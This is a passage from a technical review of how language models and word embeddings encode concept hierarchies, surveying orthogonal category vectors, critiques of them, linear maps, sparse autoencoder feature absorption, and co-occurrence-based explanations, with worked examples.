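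The clearest difference from children is the amount of data. The speech model needed about a billion words, counting repetitions, to develop its vowel structure, while a child hears about ten million in the first year. Orhan and colleagues estimate that the gap ranges from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold across the structures they studied. A network can evidently acquire sentence structure without built-in trees, but these figures are consistent with children starting with some useful bias. Children may also just have better material to learn from. McCoy and colleagues note that their training text lacked the rhythm of speech and any connection to the world. Orhan and colleagues cite work in which speech models learned speech sounds from less data after first being trained on ambient noise.

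## Concept hierarchies inside language models

The structural probe detected only weak signs of WordNet's noun categories in Llama 2. Because it predicts only distances, it also can't show whether a model represents "bird" as a category in its own right, or how that category relates to "animal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a precise answer to both questions for the last step of a language model, where the model scores every possible next word.

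### A vector for "animal"

The layers of a language model turn the text so far into a single context vector, ℓ. The output layer has another vector, g(y), for each entry y in the model's vocabulary, and it gives that entry the probability

P(y) = e^(ℓ·g(y)) / Σᵥ e^(ℓ·g(v))

where the dot stands for an inner product and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The odds of "canary" against "salmon" therefore depend only on ℓ·(g(canary) − g(salmon)).

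Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by the effect of adding it to ℓ. Adding the vector for "animal" should make every animal word more likely relative to other words. It shouldn't make "canary" more likely relative to "salmon", because then it would partly be a vector for "bird". Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has an inner product of 0. The researchers set the vector's length so that the inner product for animal words equals the squared length.

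These invented positions in two dimensions satisfy all the conditions:

| Words | Position | Inner product with "animal", (1, 0) | Inner product with "bird", (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary, robin | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Salmon, sunfish | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Oak, rose | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The step from parent to child is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Its inner product with the parent is 0, so the two are at right angles (orthogonal). If the "animal" vector had a small bird component, say (1, 0.2), adding it would raise the canary's score by 1.2 and the salmon's by 0.8. The odds of "canary" against "salmon" would grow by about half.

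By the same reasoning, successive steps down a branch, such as animal to bird and bird to songbird, are at right angles to each other. The squared lengths of the steps therefore add up along the branch, so a narrower category always has a longer vector than the category above it. If the theory held exactly, one could tell which of two related categories is broader by comparing the lengths of their vectors, but not from the distance between them.

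The right angles depend on the inner product used to measure them. The theory requires one under which concepts that vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles. Park and colleagues approximate this inner product by whitening the vocabulary's vectors, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged as long as one makes a compensating change to the context vectors.

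### Testing the vectors on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and got largely similar results with LLaMA-3-8B. Gemma-2B represents each of its about 256,000 vocabulary entries as a vector of 2,048 numbers. From WordNet, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words lie close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary.

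The researchers tested the category vector on the remaining 30% of the words. A word's inner product with the category vector, divided by that vector's squared length, should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The averages were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members scored close to 0, so the result depends on which word has which vector. The vectors of sibling categories, such as "bird" and "mammal", also resembled each other before the shuffling but not after it.

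The researchers then calculated what happens to the log-odds between pairs of words when one adds a step between two broad categories:

| Step added | Change between those categories | Subcategories compared | Change between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal and food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete and player | −0.15 |

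A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average effect on mammals and reptiles is tiny, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still change threefold. Because scores are inner products, the change is the same in every context, and one can calculate it from the vocabulary's vectors alone, without any text. The calculation therefore checks the geometry of the output layer more than it tests how the model behaves.

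The theory predicts that the vector from a parent concept to its child is at right angles to the parent's own vector. Across the WordNet categories, the cosine between the two vectors was close to 0, as predicted.

### Right angles without a hierarchy

Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that Park and colleagues would have found much the same geometry without any learned hierarchy, partly because whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors towards right angles.

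They illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening can put all the vectors exactly at right angles. Suppose the letters a, b and c form an invented category called "blegg", and a alone forms a subcategory called "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of "blegg" with "lant" is ⅓, and so is its inner product with itself. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore at right angles to "blegg", although neither category means anything. (The original example uses sums instead of averages, for which this equation fails, but the argument works with averages.)

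Park and colleagues do a similar calculation in an appendix, with an invented category consisting of "dog", "sandwich" and "running". They agree that nesting one set of words inside another can produce right angles, so the dispute is about whether their controls rule out this explanation.

One control replaces the parent with a random category, and the cosine moves far from 0. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this contrast largely follows from the random category's vector having a length greater than zero. The step from the random category to the child includes subtracting that vector. If the child and the random category have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the subtraction gives the step a cosine of −0.71 with the random category.

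In the other, better control, the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words and estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine then fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones.

The sampling itself can explain the −0.2. Suppose a parent has 100 words, all at right angles to one another, and a child has 50 of them. The two samples contain 70 and 35 words and share about 24.5. The inner product of the two averages is 24.5/(70 × 35) = 0.010, while the inner product of the parent's average with itself is 1/70 = 0.014. These two values no longer cancel, and the cosine is about −0.24. Real animal words point partly the same way, so any 70% of them have nearly the same average and the effect mostly disappears.

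This control therefore shows that words in a category resemble one another, which is evidence of nested similarity. The right angle adds less evidence, because a category's average is the weighted average of its subcategories' averages. The weighted steps from the category's average to its subcategories' averages cancel out, so they can't all point partly in the direction of the category's average or all point partly against it. Park and colleagues' vectors are only roughly averages, and some steps could still be far from perpendicular, but angles near 90° are not very surprising. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to 0.

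*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports right angles for categories of random objects and for an output layer with random, untrained vectors. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that right angles are a sign of learned hierarchy. The paper's example about sadness is weaker evidence. The critics expected words for joy to have negative values along the vector for "sadness" and found values near zero, but Park and colleagues' theory predicts zero for every word outside a category, including words with the opposite meaning.

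Gemma's output layer thus groups words by category, including held-out words. Exact right angles aren't needed to explain this grouping, since Nava and Wyart use how often words occur near one another to derive a hierarchical geometry without them.

### Below the output layer

Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory applies only to the last layer, because it relies on the formula that turns vectors into word probabilities. Each vocabulary entry has one fixed vector in that layer, while in earlier layers a word's representation depends on the surrounding text.

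Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how a word's representation changes with the prompt. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about, for example, the word's conceptual category or its sensory properties. Changing the prompt moved the vectors for different words in different directions, and the main direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in these movements. A single vector for a word such as "canary" is therefore an approximation at best. The relations between words were nevertheless similar across models.

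Right angles are also less common in the middle layers, at least without whitening. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) constructed 32 axes of meaning, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the activity of two Llama models. If the axes were at right angles and equally long, the top three principal components would account for 9% of their variance. They accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. Pushing a word along one axis also changed how the models rated it on other axes, in proportion to how closely the axes aligned. Pushing a middle layer towards "animal" would probably change other meanings too, although the axes in this study aren't levels of a taxonomy.

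### A separate map for each level

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in these earlier layers. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, theirs also handles names that take up several vocabulary entries. They used trees of locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, with three or four levels below the root. One chain runs from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete.

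The method starts with a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". Let s be the model's activity for "Osaka" in one layer, and o its activity for "Japan" in a later one. The researchers approximate the computation between the two by a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

They obtain W from the model by measuring how slight changes in s would change the later activity and averaging over examples. Each level of each tree has its own W, so the step from city to country uses a different one from the step from country to region.

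Running the map backwards turns the activity for a parent into a direction for its children:

v = W†(o − b)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. The researchers average v over examples and scale it to length 1. The vector for "part of Japan" is then a kind of prototype for places in Japan. To find a place's parent, they choose the vector that has the largest inner product with the place's activity.

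Since v comes from the parent's own activity, the method can identify parents that were absent from training. This let Sakata and colleagues hold out whole branches. For locations, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They used only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the scores measure how well the maps recover information the model already had.

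They also tried to change the model's answers. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activity for "Paris" in every layer and added the one for "part of Germany". An intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree, with a standard linear classifier for comparison:

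| Domain | Correct parents, linear maps | Correct parents, classifier | Successful interventions, linear maps | Successful interventions, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The classifier did worse even though the researchers trained it on some of the test data. They did this because it can't predict a parent that is missing from its training data.

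The interventions make this stronger evidence than a probe alone would be, but they failed in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases. One made a model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, while another failed to make a model treat LeBron James as a tennis player. Success also varied between models. On the facts that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B, the largest, scored between 0.58 and 0.90 on finding parents, but interventions on it succeeded only 12% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on research topics fell to 12% on this smaller set of facts. The other two models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, so all four are small by the standards of 2026.

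Separate maps can also produce inconsistent answers. For Leping, a place in China, the maps produced India as the country but correctly produced Eastern Asia as the region. For the dolphin, they produced "cetacean" and then "fish". A stored tree can contain a wrong link, but following its links would lead from India to Eastern Asia only if the tree itself placed India there.

### Where the maps find the information

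Sakata and colleagues limited how many dimensions the inverse map could use. The scores peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, while the models' layers have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. The hierarchical information therefore takes up a fairly small part of the space, but far more than the two or three dimensions a plot can show.

Each domain mostly uses its own part of the model's activation space. When the researchers trained a map on one domain and tested it on another, it still found many of the right parents, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The dimensions the maps used also overlapped less between domains than within them. Accuracy may have held up because a child's activity often resembles its parent's, so even a poorly matched map can pick out the right parent.

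Locations also differ from the other domains in that their links mean "part of" instead of "is a". *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) looked for a single "part of" direction in language models and found little sign of one. Only 10% to 14% of part–whole pairs aligned with the average direction more closely than every random pair did, and different classes of parts and wholes had very different directions. A map for each domain suits such data better than a single shared direction.

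Although the domains occupy different dimensions, Sakata and colleagues conclude that their hierarchies have a similar shape. In plots, the vectors form a cluster for each branch, and within a branch they are arranged by level. The researchers compared shapes without matching individual items by using persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and holes appear as one joins points that are increasingly far apart. The average difference between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text.

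That comparison is somewhat biased towards the conclusion. The vectors for the five domains had all gone through an inverse map, averaging and scaling to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model. Some of the similarity may come from this processing. A fairer baseline would apply the same steps to nouns with randomly assigned parents.

### When a sparse autoencoder merges parent and child

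Park and Sakata both started from a list of categories, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't need. This kind of autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent another network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example in which one feature of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening that feature made the model write about the bridge.

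For an activity vector x, a common version of the training objective is to minimise

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ is how active the feature is, which is never negative. The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty causes trouble when one feature implies another. Suppose that the activity for a salmon is (2, 0) and for a canary (2, 1), where the first number means "animal" and the second records what is special about birds. Two dictionaries reconstruct both animals perfectly:

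| Dictionary | Total activity for the salmon | Total activity for the canary |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (1, 0) and "bird step" (0, 1) | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| "Animal" (1, 0) and merged "bird" (0.89, 0.45) | 2 | 2.24 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, because one diagonal move is shorter than two moves at right angles. A penalty on the number of active features would also be lower, since the canary needs one feature instead of two. An ordinary encoder can learn this solution. Its "animal" feature can subtract twice the second number from the first and set negative results to 0, which gives 2 for the salmon and 0 for the canary.

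The feature still appears to represent "animal" on most examples, but it doesn't activate for birds. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the child feature has absorbed the parent. Someone who relied on the "animal" feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent canaries as animals, although the first number is 2 for both.

Merging works only because every bird is an animal. If the bird component also occurred alone, as (0, 1), reconstructing it with the merged dictionary would require a negative amount of "animal", which the autoencoder doesn't allow.

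Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found the problem in autoencoders trained on real language models. They studied features for the first letter of a word, where "short" implies "starts with S" just as "canary" implies "animal". One feature was active on words starting with S but not on "short", because a feature for that word was active instead. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

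Park and colleagues suggest replacing features such as "animal" and "bird", whose directions are similar, with "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird". The new pair is easier to tell apart and just as easy to interpret. This is the first dictionary in the table, but an ordinary sparsity penalty pushes training away from it.

### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective to train dictionaries of increasing size, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activity without using the features outside it.

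Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "animal". For the canary, its error is 1² = 1 if "animal" is active, but 2² + 1² = 5 if a bird feature has absorbed "animal" and left it inactive. Merging still reduces the penalty by 0.76λ, but the extra error of 4 outweighs this unless λ is very large. Broad features therefore tend to end up in the small dictionaries and narrow ones in the large dictionaries. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method reduced absorption and made it easier to remove a chosen concept, but reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

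This protection disappears if the parent and the child enter at the same level, because the smaller dictionaries then contain neither. Nesting also creates a new problem. When a dictionary contains a parent feature but not its children, the best direction for the parent leans towards its most common children. In the example, it leans 3° towards birds if a tenth of the animals are birds, and 15° if half are. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe this effect in autoencoders with too few features and propose a version of the Matryoshka method that reduces it.

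In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder instead. Theirs uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best matches the activity, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. With the first dictionary in the table, it would choose "animal" for the canary, leaving (0, 1), and then "bird step". The researchers report that this recovers hierarchical features that standard autoencoders fail to capture. However, matching pursuit doesn't remove the reward for merging. If the dictionary already contains the merged bird feature, matching pursuit picks it first, because it matches the canary better than "animal" does (2.24 to 2).

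In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each broad feature its own small dictionary of narrower ones, which the autoencoder uses only when the broad feature is active. For example, a "bird" feature under "animal" can be active only when "animal" is. They report better reconstruction and more interpretable features.

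Like hierarchical clustering, though, this autoencoder produces a tree from any data, so its tree should likewise be compared with other shapes. A flat autoencoder doesn't force the directions it learns into any particular arrangement. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of such directions that found parallelograms, in which roughly the same step leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". A parallelogram is a small grid, so a method that allowed only trees would have to break it up.

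## Whether word co-occurrence is enough to produce the hierarchy

Park and colleagues explain the geometry of the "animal" and "bird" vectors by a requirement that adding one to the context should change some word probabilities and leave others unchanged. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler explanation, that words for related things tend to appear near each other in text and that a table of how often they do so already contains the hierarchy. A method that compresses this table well will reproduce the hierarchy whether or not the hierarchy is useful to it.

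The argument has three premises. Words that are close together in WordNet co-occur more often than words that are far apart. Training turns the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table into word vectors. If co-occurrence falls with distance in a regular tree, the strongest patterns in the table include the tree's forks, with broad forks giving stronger patterns than narrow ones.

### Counting neighbours

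Nava and Wyart took the text of English Wikipedia, removed every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun, and counted how often the remaining words appeared within 16 places of each other. Closer pairs counted for more. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of all pairs made up of words i and j, and PᵢPⱼ is the share one would expect by chance, the table's entry for the two words is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

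M is 0 for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Averaged over thousands of pairs, it falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of WordNet links between the words:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

| Links apart | Example | M from the formula | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
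| 2 | Bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | Bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | Bird and tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The decline also holds among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same level, so it isn't just a difference between broad and narrow categories. But these are averages, and the theory leaves out the variation around them. For example, "bird" and "tree" probably occur together much more than 1% above chance, because birds nest in trees. The published error bars show the uncertainty in each average, not how much individual pairs vary.

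### From the table to the vectors

The second premise concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from its neighbours in text. Training raises the inner product x of two words' vectors each time the words appear together, and lowers it each time the algorithm pairs them at random. With k random pairs for every real one, the two pressures balance when

Pᵢⱼ(1 − σ(x)) = k PᵢPⱼ σ(x)

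where σ is the S-shaped curve from the first section. Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, this gives

x = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) − log k

Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec approximates a co-occurrence table without ever building one. Their proof assumes the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to take its ideal value. Real vectors have far fewer, and the proof doesn't determine which approximation training produces in that case.

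Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the compromise for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the training error with an approximation that is accurate for small inner products, and weighted the word pairs so that all of them count equally. Apart from constants, the error then becomes

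‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where each row of W is a word's vector. The best vectors with 100 dimensions use the 100 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. (The eigenvalue is the number by which multiplying by M scales an eigenvector.) A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is the value the eigenvector gives it, times the square root of the eigenvalue. Training learns the eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first, much as Saxe and colleagues' networks learn modes, but without needing whitened inputs.

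On Wikipedia, the simplified method closely matched real word2vec, but with most other weightings, Karkada and colleagues can't say which vectors training would produce. In the tests below, Nava and Wyart calculated each word's 2,048 coordinates from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table instead of training word2vec. Their "word2vec" results therefore test whether real co-occurrence is tree-like enough, but assume the second premise.

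### A tree of seven words

As an example, take a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "flower" and "tree" under "plant". A seven-by-seven table gives f(d) for each pair of words. Swapping "bird" with "fish", or the whole animal branch with the plant branch, leaves the table unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the table's eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either has the same value for every word at a given level, or has opposite values on the two sides of one fork and zero everywhere else.

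The simplest contrast gives "bird" 1, "fish" −1 and everything else 0. The total for "bird" is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and the total for "fish" is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so its total is 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80, and the same calculation gives 1.80 for the contrast between "flower" and "tree".

"Animal" and "plant" are also two links apart, so a contrast between those two words alone would have a strength of 1.80 as well. But the words below them can join in. "Bird" co-occurs more with "animal" than with "plant", so putting it on the animal side strengthens the pattern. Give "animal" 1.15, "bird" and "fish" 1 each, and the plant branch the same values with a minus sign. The total for "bird" is then

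1.967 + 0.166 + 1.15 × (0.572 − 0.048) − 2 × 0.014 = 2.71

and the other totals are also 2.71 times their starting values. These are the four strongest eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1:

| Pattern | Organism | Animal | Plant | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| Animals against plants | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 2.71 |
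| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in every regular tree where M depends only on distance. The calculation for a tall branch contains the calculation for a shorter one, with extra words added, and adding words can't lower the largest eigenvalue. If M is also positive and falls with distance, the strongest eigenvector at each fork gives all the words on one side the same sign.

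The depth pattern comes first but carries no information about the branches. It might help distinguish general words from specific ones, though "organism" and "animal" hardly differ on it.

The remaining eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The 1.73 belongs to a second depth pattern, which is only slightly weaker than the two narrow splits, so small irregularities in real counts could easily mix it with them. The animal–plant split's eigenvalue is at least 0.76 away from every other, so that split is the safest prediction.

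"Broad before narrow" here describes the strength of the patterns, not necessarily the order in which word2vec learns them. Training learns the eigenvectors of the whole vocabulary in turn, and these may differ from the eigenvectors of the seven words alone.

### Thousands of sampled trees

For the main test, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, choosing trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children. They found 21 words that could serve as the top of such a tree and drew up to 5,000 trees for each. They then used the alignment score described earlier to compare the strongest components of the real vectors with those predicted by f(d).

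Both the vectors calculated from Wikipedia and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predictions much better than vectors assigned to the wrong words. They also matched better than a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled them among the positions in the tree. 144 words could serve as the top of a seven-word tree, and most of those trees still matched the predictions better than this control. A different formula for the decline with distance gave similar results.

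Like any test against shuffled labels, these controls leave open whether a ring or a grid would fit as well.

The choice of words also made the test easier, because Nava and Wyart kept only the 11,735 of their 17,566 nouns that they could assign to one sense each. An ambiguous word such as "crane" has a single row in the co-occurrence table, which combines counts from sentences about birds and sentences about machinery. A language model can tell from the context which crane a sentence is about, but the theory doesn't explain how.

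WordNet is much less regular than the sampled trees. The proof extends to trees with more than two children per word, provided all words at the same level have the same number. Without that condition, a narrow split can outrank a broad one, because a split's strength depends on how many words lie below it rather than how near the top it is. Suppose "organism" also had a child "fungus", with "mushroom" and "mould" below it and nothing below those. The split between "mushroom" and "mould" would have an eigenvalue of 1.80. A split between "songbird" and "waterbird", one level lower but with two species under each, would have an eigenvalue of 2.71.

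The researchers also tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and of a small Llama model, prompting each with a single word such as "Cat". The match was still better than in the controls, but much weaker than for the output vectors, perhaps because the output vectors, like word2vec's, don't depend on context. Nobody has yet extended the theory to the training of a transformer, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee the success observed with Gemma.

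### Rings and maps from the same cause

If co-occurrence produces the hierarchy, concepts that aren't arranged in a tree should produce other shapes. The four seasons, for example, form a cycle, so d in the same f(d) counts steps around the year. The contrast between winter and summer then has an eigenvalue of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, as does the contrast between spring and autumn. These two contrasts are equal in size and at right angles, so they put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order.

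*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) links the geometry of word vectors to co-occurrence in real text. How often two months are mentioned together depends mostly on the time between them. Given this pattern, the theory predicts that each coordinate of the months' vectors rises and falls as a wave over the year. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, as the broadest splits do in a tree, and plotting the two slowest waves against each other puts the months in a circle. By similar reasoning, the theory predicts that historical years form an open curve and American states form a rough map. All of these shapes appear in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside language models.

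Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning the chords upside down, barely changes how often they occur together. The predicted arrangement is two interlocking circles, one for major chords and one for minor, and the chords' calculated positions match it with an average cosine of 0.98. The sibling-swapping argument for trees is of the same kind, so a circle, a map and a taxonomy would differ only in which words can be exchanged without changing the co-occurrence counts.

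In the most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts that seem to matter most, removing every entry for one month against another from the Wikipedia table. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products nearly matched the deleted entries. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more with December than with August, and "beach", which does the reverse. A great many words vary with the season, so deleting only 144 entries hardly changes the strongest seasonal patterns.

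Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a similar explanation for why the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen" even after the co-occurrences of those pairs are deleted. Taxonomies may work the same way. "Canary" could end up near "robin" because both appear with "nest" and "sing", even in a text that never mentions them together. If so, the direct co-occurrence in Nava and Wyart's first premise partly results from these shared contexts, and the hierarchy should be harder to erase than their premise alone suggests. Nava and Wyart don't report a deletion test for trees.

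### Whether the geometry exists because it is useful

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their most direct evidence concerns the right angle between a category's vector and the step to a subcategory, which Park and colleagues had derived from function. Nava and Wyart built vectors from f(d) alone and measured the angle in the same way. The angle was again close to 90°, though not exactly 90° even without noise, so vectors can evidently have this property without being designed to steer a model.

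That makes right angles weaker evidence of function, but it adds little support for co-occurrence, because nested averages tend to produce right angles anyway. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular steps at every layer of the models it examined. Park and colleagues' derivation covers only the last layer, so it can't fully explain this result.

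The case that the geometry arises because it is useful is stronger where a model demonstrably uses it. Karkada and colleagues, who also trace the geometry to statistics, cite work showing that language models use circular patterns to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. But a model can use a structure that arose for another reason, so this doesn't establish why the geometry arose.

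Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Word2vec's vectors reflect co-occurrence because they are trained to predict which words appear together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds the same link in a simplified model of next-word prediction, where concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. In that sense, the geometry helps with prediction on either view. The two views still differ on whether a transformer builds more of a hierarchy than pair counts would give it, because representing a canary as a bird helps with something other than predicting which words appear together.

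Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, come closest to a controlled test. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a three-level tree defined only by the properties they shared. They then mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary training text of real language models. Each block of invented facts covered all eight entities in random order, so a name appeared no closer to its siblings than to the others. After this training, clustering one model's activity recovered the whole tree, one of 315 possible arrangements, which clustering had failed to do before. A property taught for one entity also spread more to its sibling than to entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties.

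Transformers can therefore learn a hierarchy from shared neighbours, as with the months. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, since grouping the entities also helps a model predict their shared properties. But it does show that co-occurrence counts aren't the only influence. Among models of 70 million to 7 billion weights given the same added text, larger models generalised less along the tree, and models with more prior ordinary training generalised more. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the facts one by one. These comparisons measured the models' predictions, not the distances between entities, so the tree may be equally clear in the larger models but have less effect on their predictions.

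Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One is to train a transformer on text whose words have been shuffled within short stretches. The shuffling would largely preserve which words occur near each other but destroy the sentences' meaning. If co-occurrence counts are enough, the transformer should still learn the hierarchy.

The other would look at words for which the counts and the taxonomy disagree, since an average over thousands of trees can't reveal such cases. Text about dolphins probably shares many words with text about fish, so co-occurrence should pull "dolphin" towards "salmon". One could calculate the position of "dolphin" expected from the counts and compare it with the word's actual position in each layer of a language model. If the actual position was closer to the mammals, and moving the word back to the expected position made the model less likely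 to answer that dolphins produce milk, that would be good evidence that prediction had added something to the hierarchy.

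## What an explicit structure can do that a learned pattern cannot

A model based on word counts may place "dolphin" close to "salmon", but a stored tree keeps it under "mammal" whatever words surround it in text. People used to have to write these trees themselves, but in 2008 the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that takes a table of features and works out both what kind of structure suits it and where each item belongs.

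### Choosing a form from a list

The program has a list of structural forms, including trees, rings, chains, grids and separate clusters. Each form is a rule about links. In a ring, for example, every node has exactly two neighbours. The program looks for the form F and the particular structure S that are most probable given the table of data D:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

P(F) is the probability of the form before seeing any data, and P(S | F) is 0 for any structure that breaks the form's rule. P(D | S) measures how well the structure explains the features, on the assumption that linked items tend to share them. Lake and colleagues, who use nearly the same measure, write it for a single feature f as

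P(f | S) ∝ exp(−½ Σ s (fᵢ − fⱼ)²)

where the sum runs over the links, s is the strength of a link, and fᵢ and fⱼ are the feature's values for the two items it joins.

Suppose we put the four living things from earlier in a chain, with every link at strength 1. In the order canary, salmon, oak, rose, neighbours differ on 2, 4 and 2 of the seven properties, so the exponents add up to −4. In the order canary, oak, salmon, rose, every pair of neighbours differs on 4, so the exponents add up to −6. The table is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as probable under the first chain as under the second.

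A link between two items that mostly agree improves the fit. The probabilities of all possible features have to add up to 1, so a link that makes disagreement less probable also makes agreement more probable. A graph with no links is therefore not necessarily the best fit, even though it has no disagreements to penalise.

Kemp and Tenenbaum's program found a tree for animals, a ring for colours, a chain from liberal to conservative for Supreme Court justices, and separate cliques for friendships among prisoners.

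### A preference for few links

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum removed the list of forms. In their version, each object attaches to one group, and the groups can link to one another in any pattern. The program looks for the graph with the highest score:

Σ log P(f | S) − β × (number of links)

The first part adds up the fit over all the features. The second is a penalty for each link, with β set to 6 in most of the experiments, so an extra link improves the score only if it makes the data more than e⁶ (about 400) times more probable.

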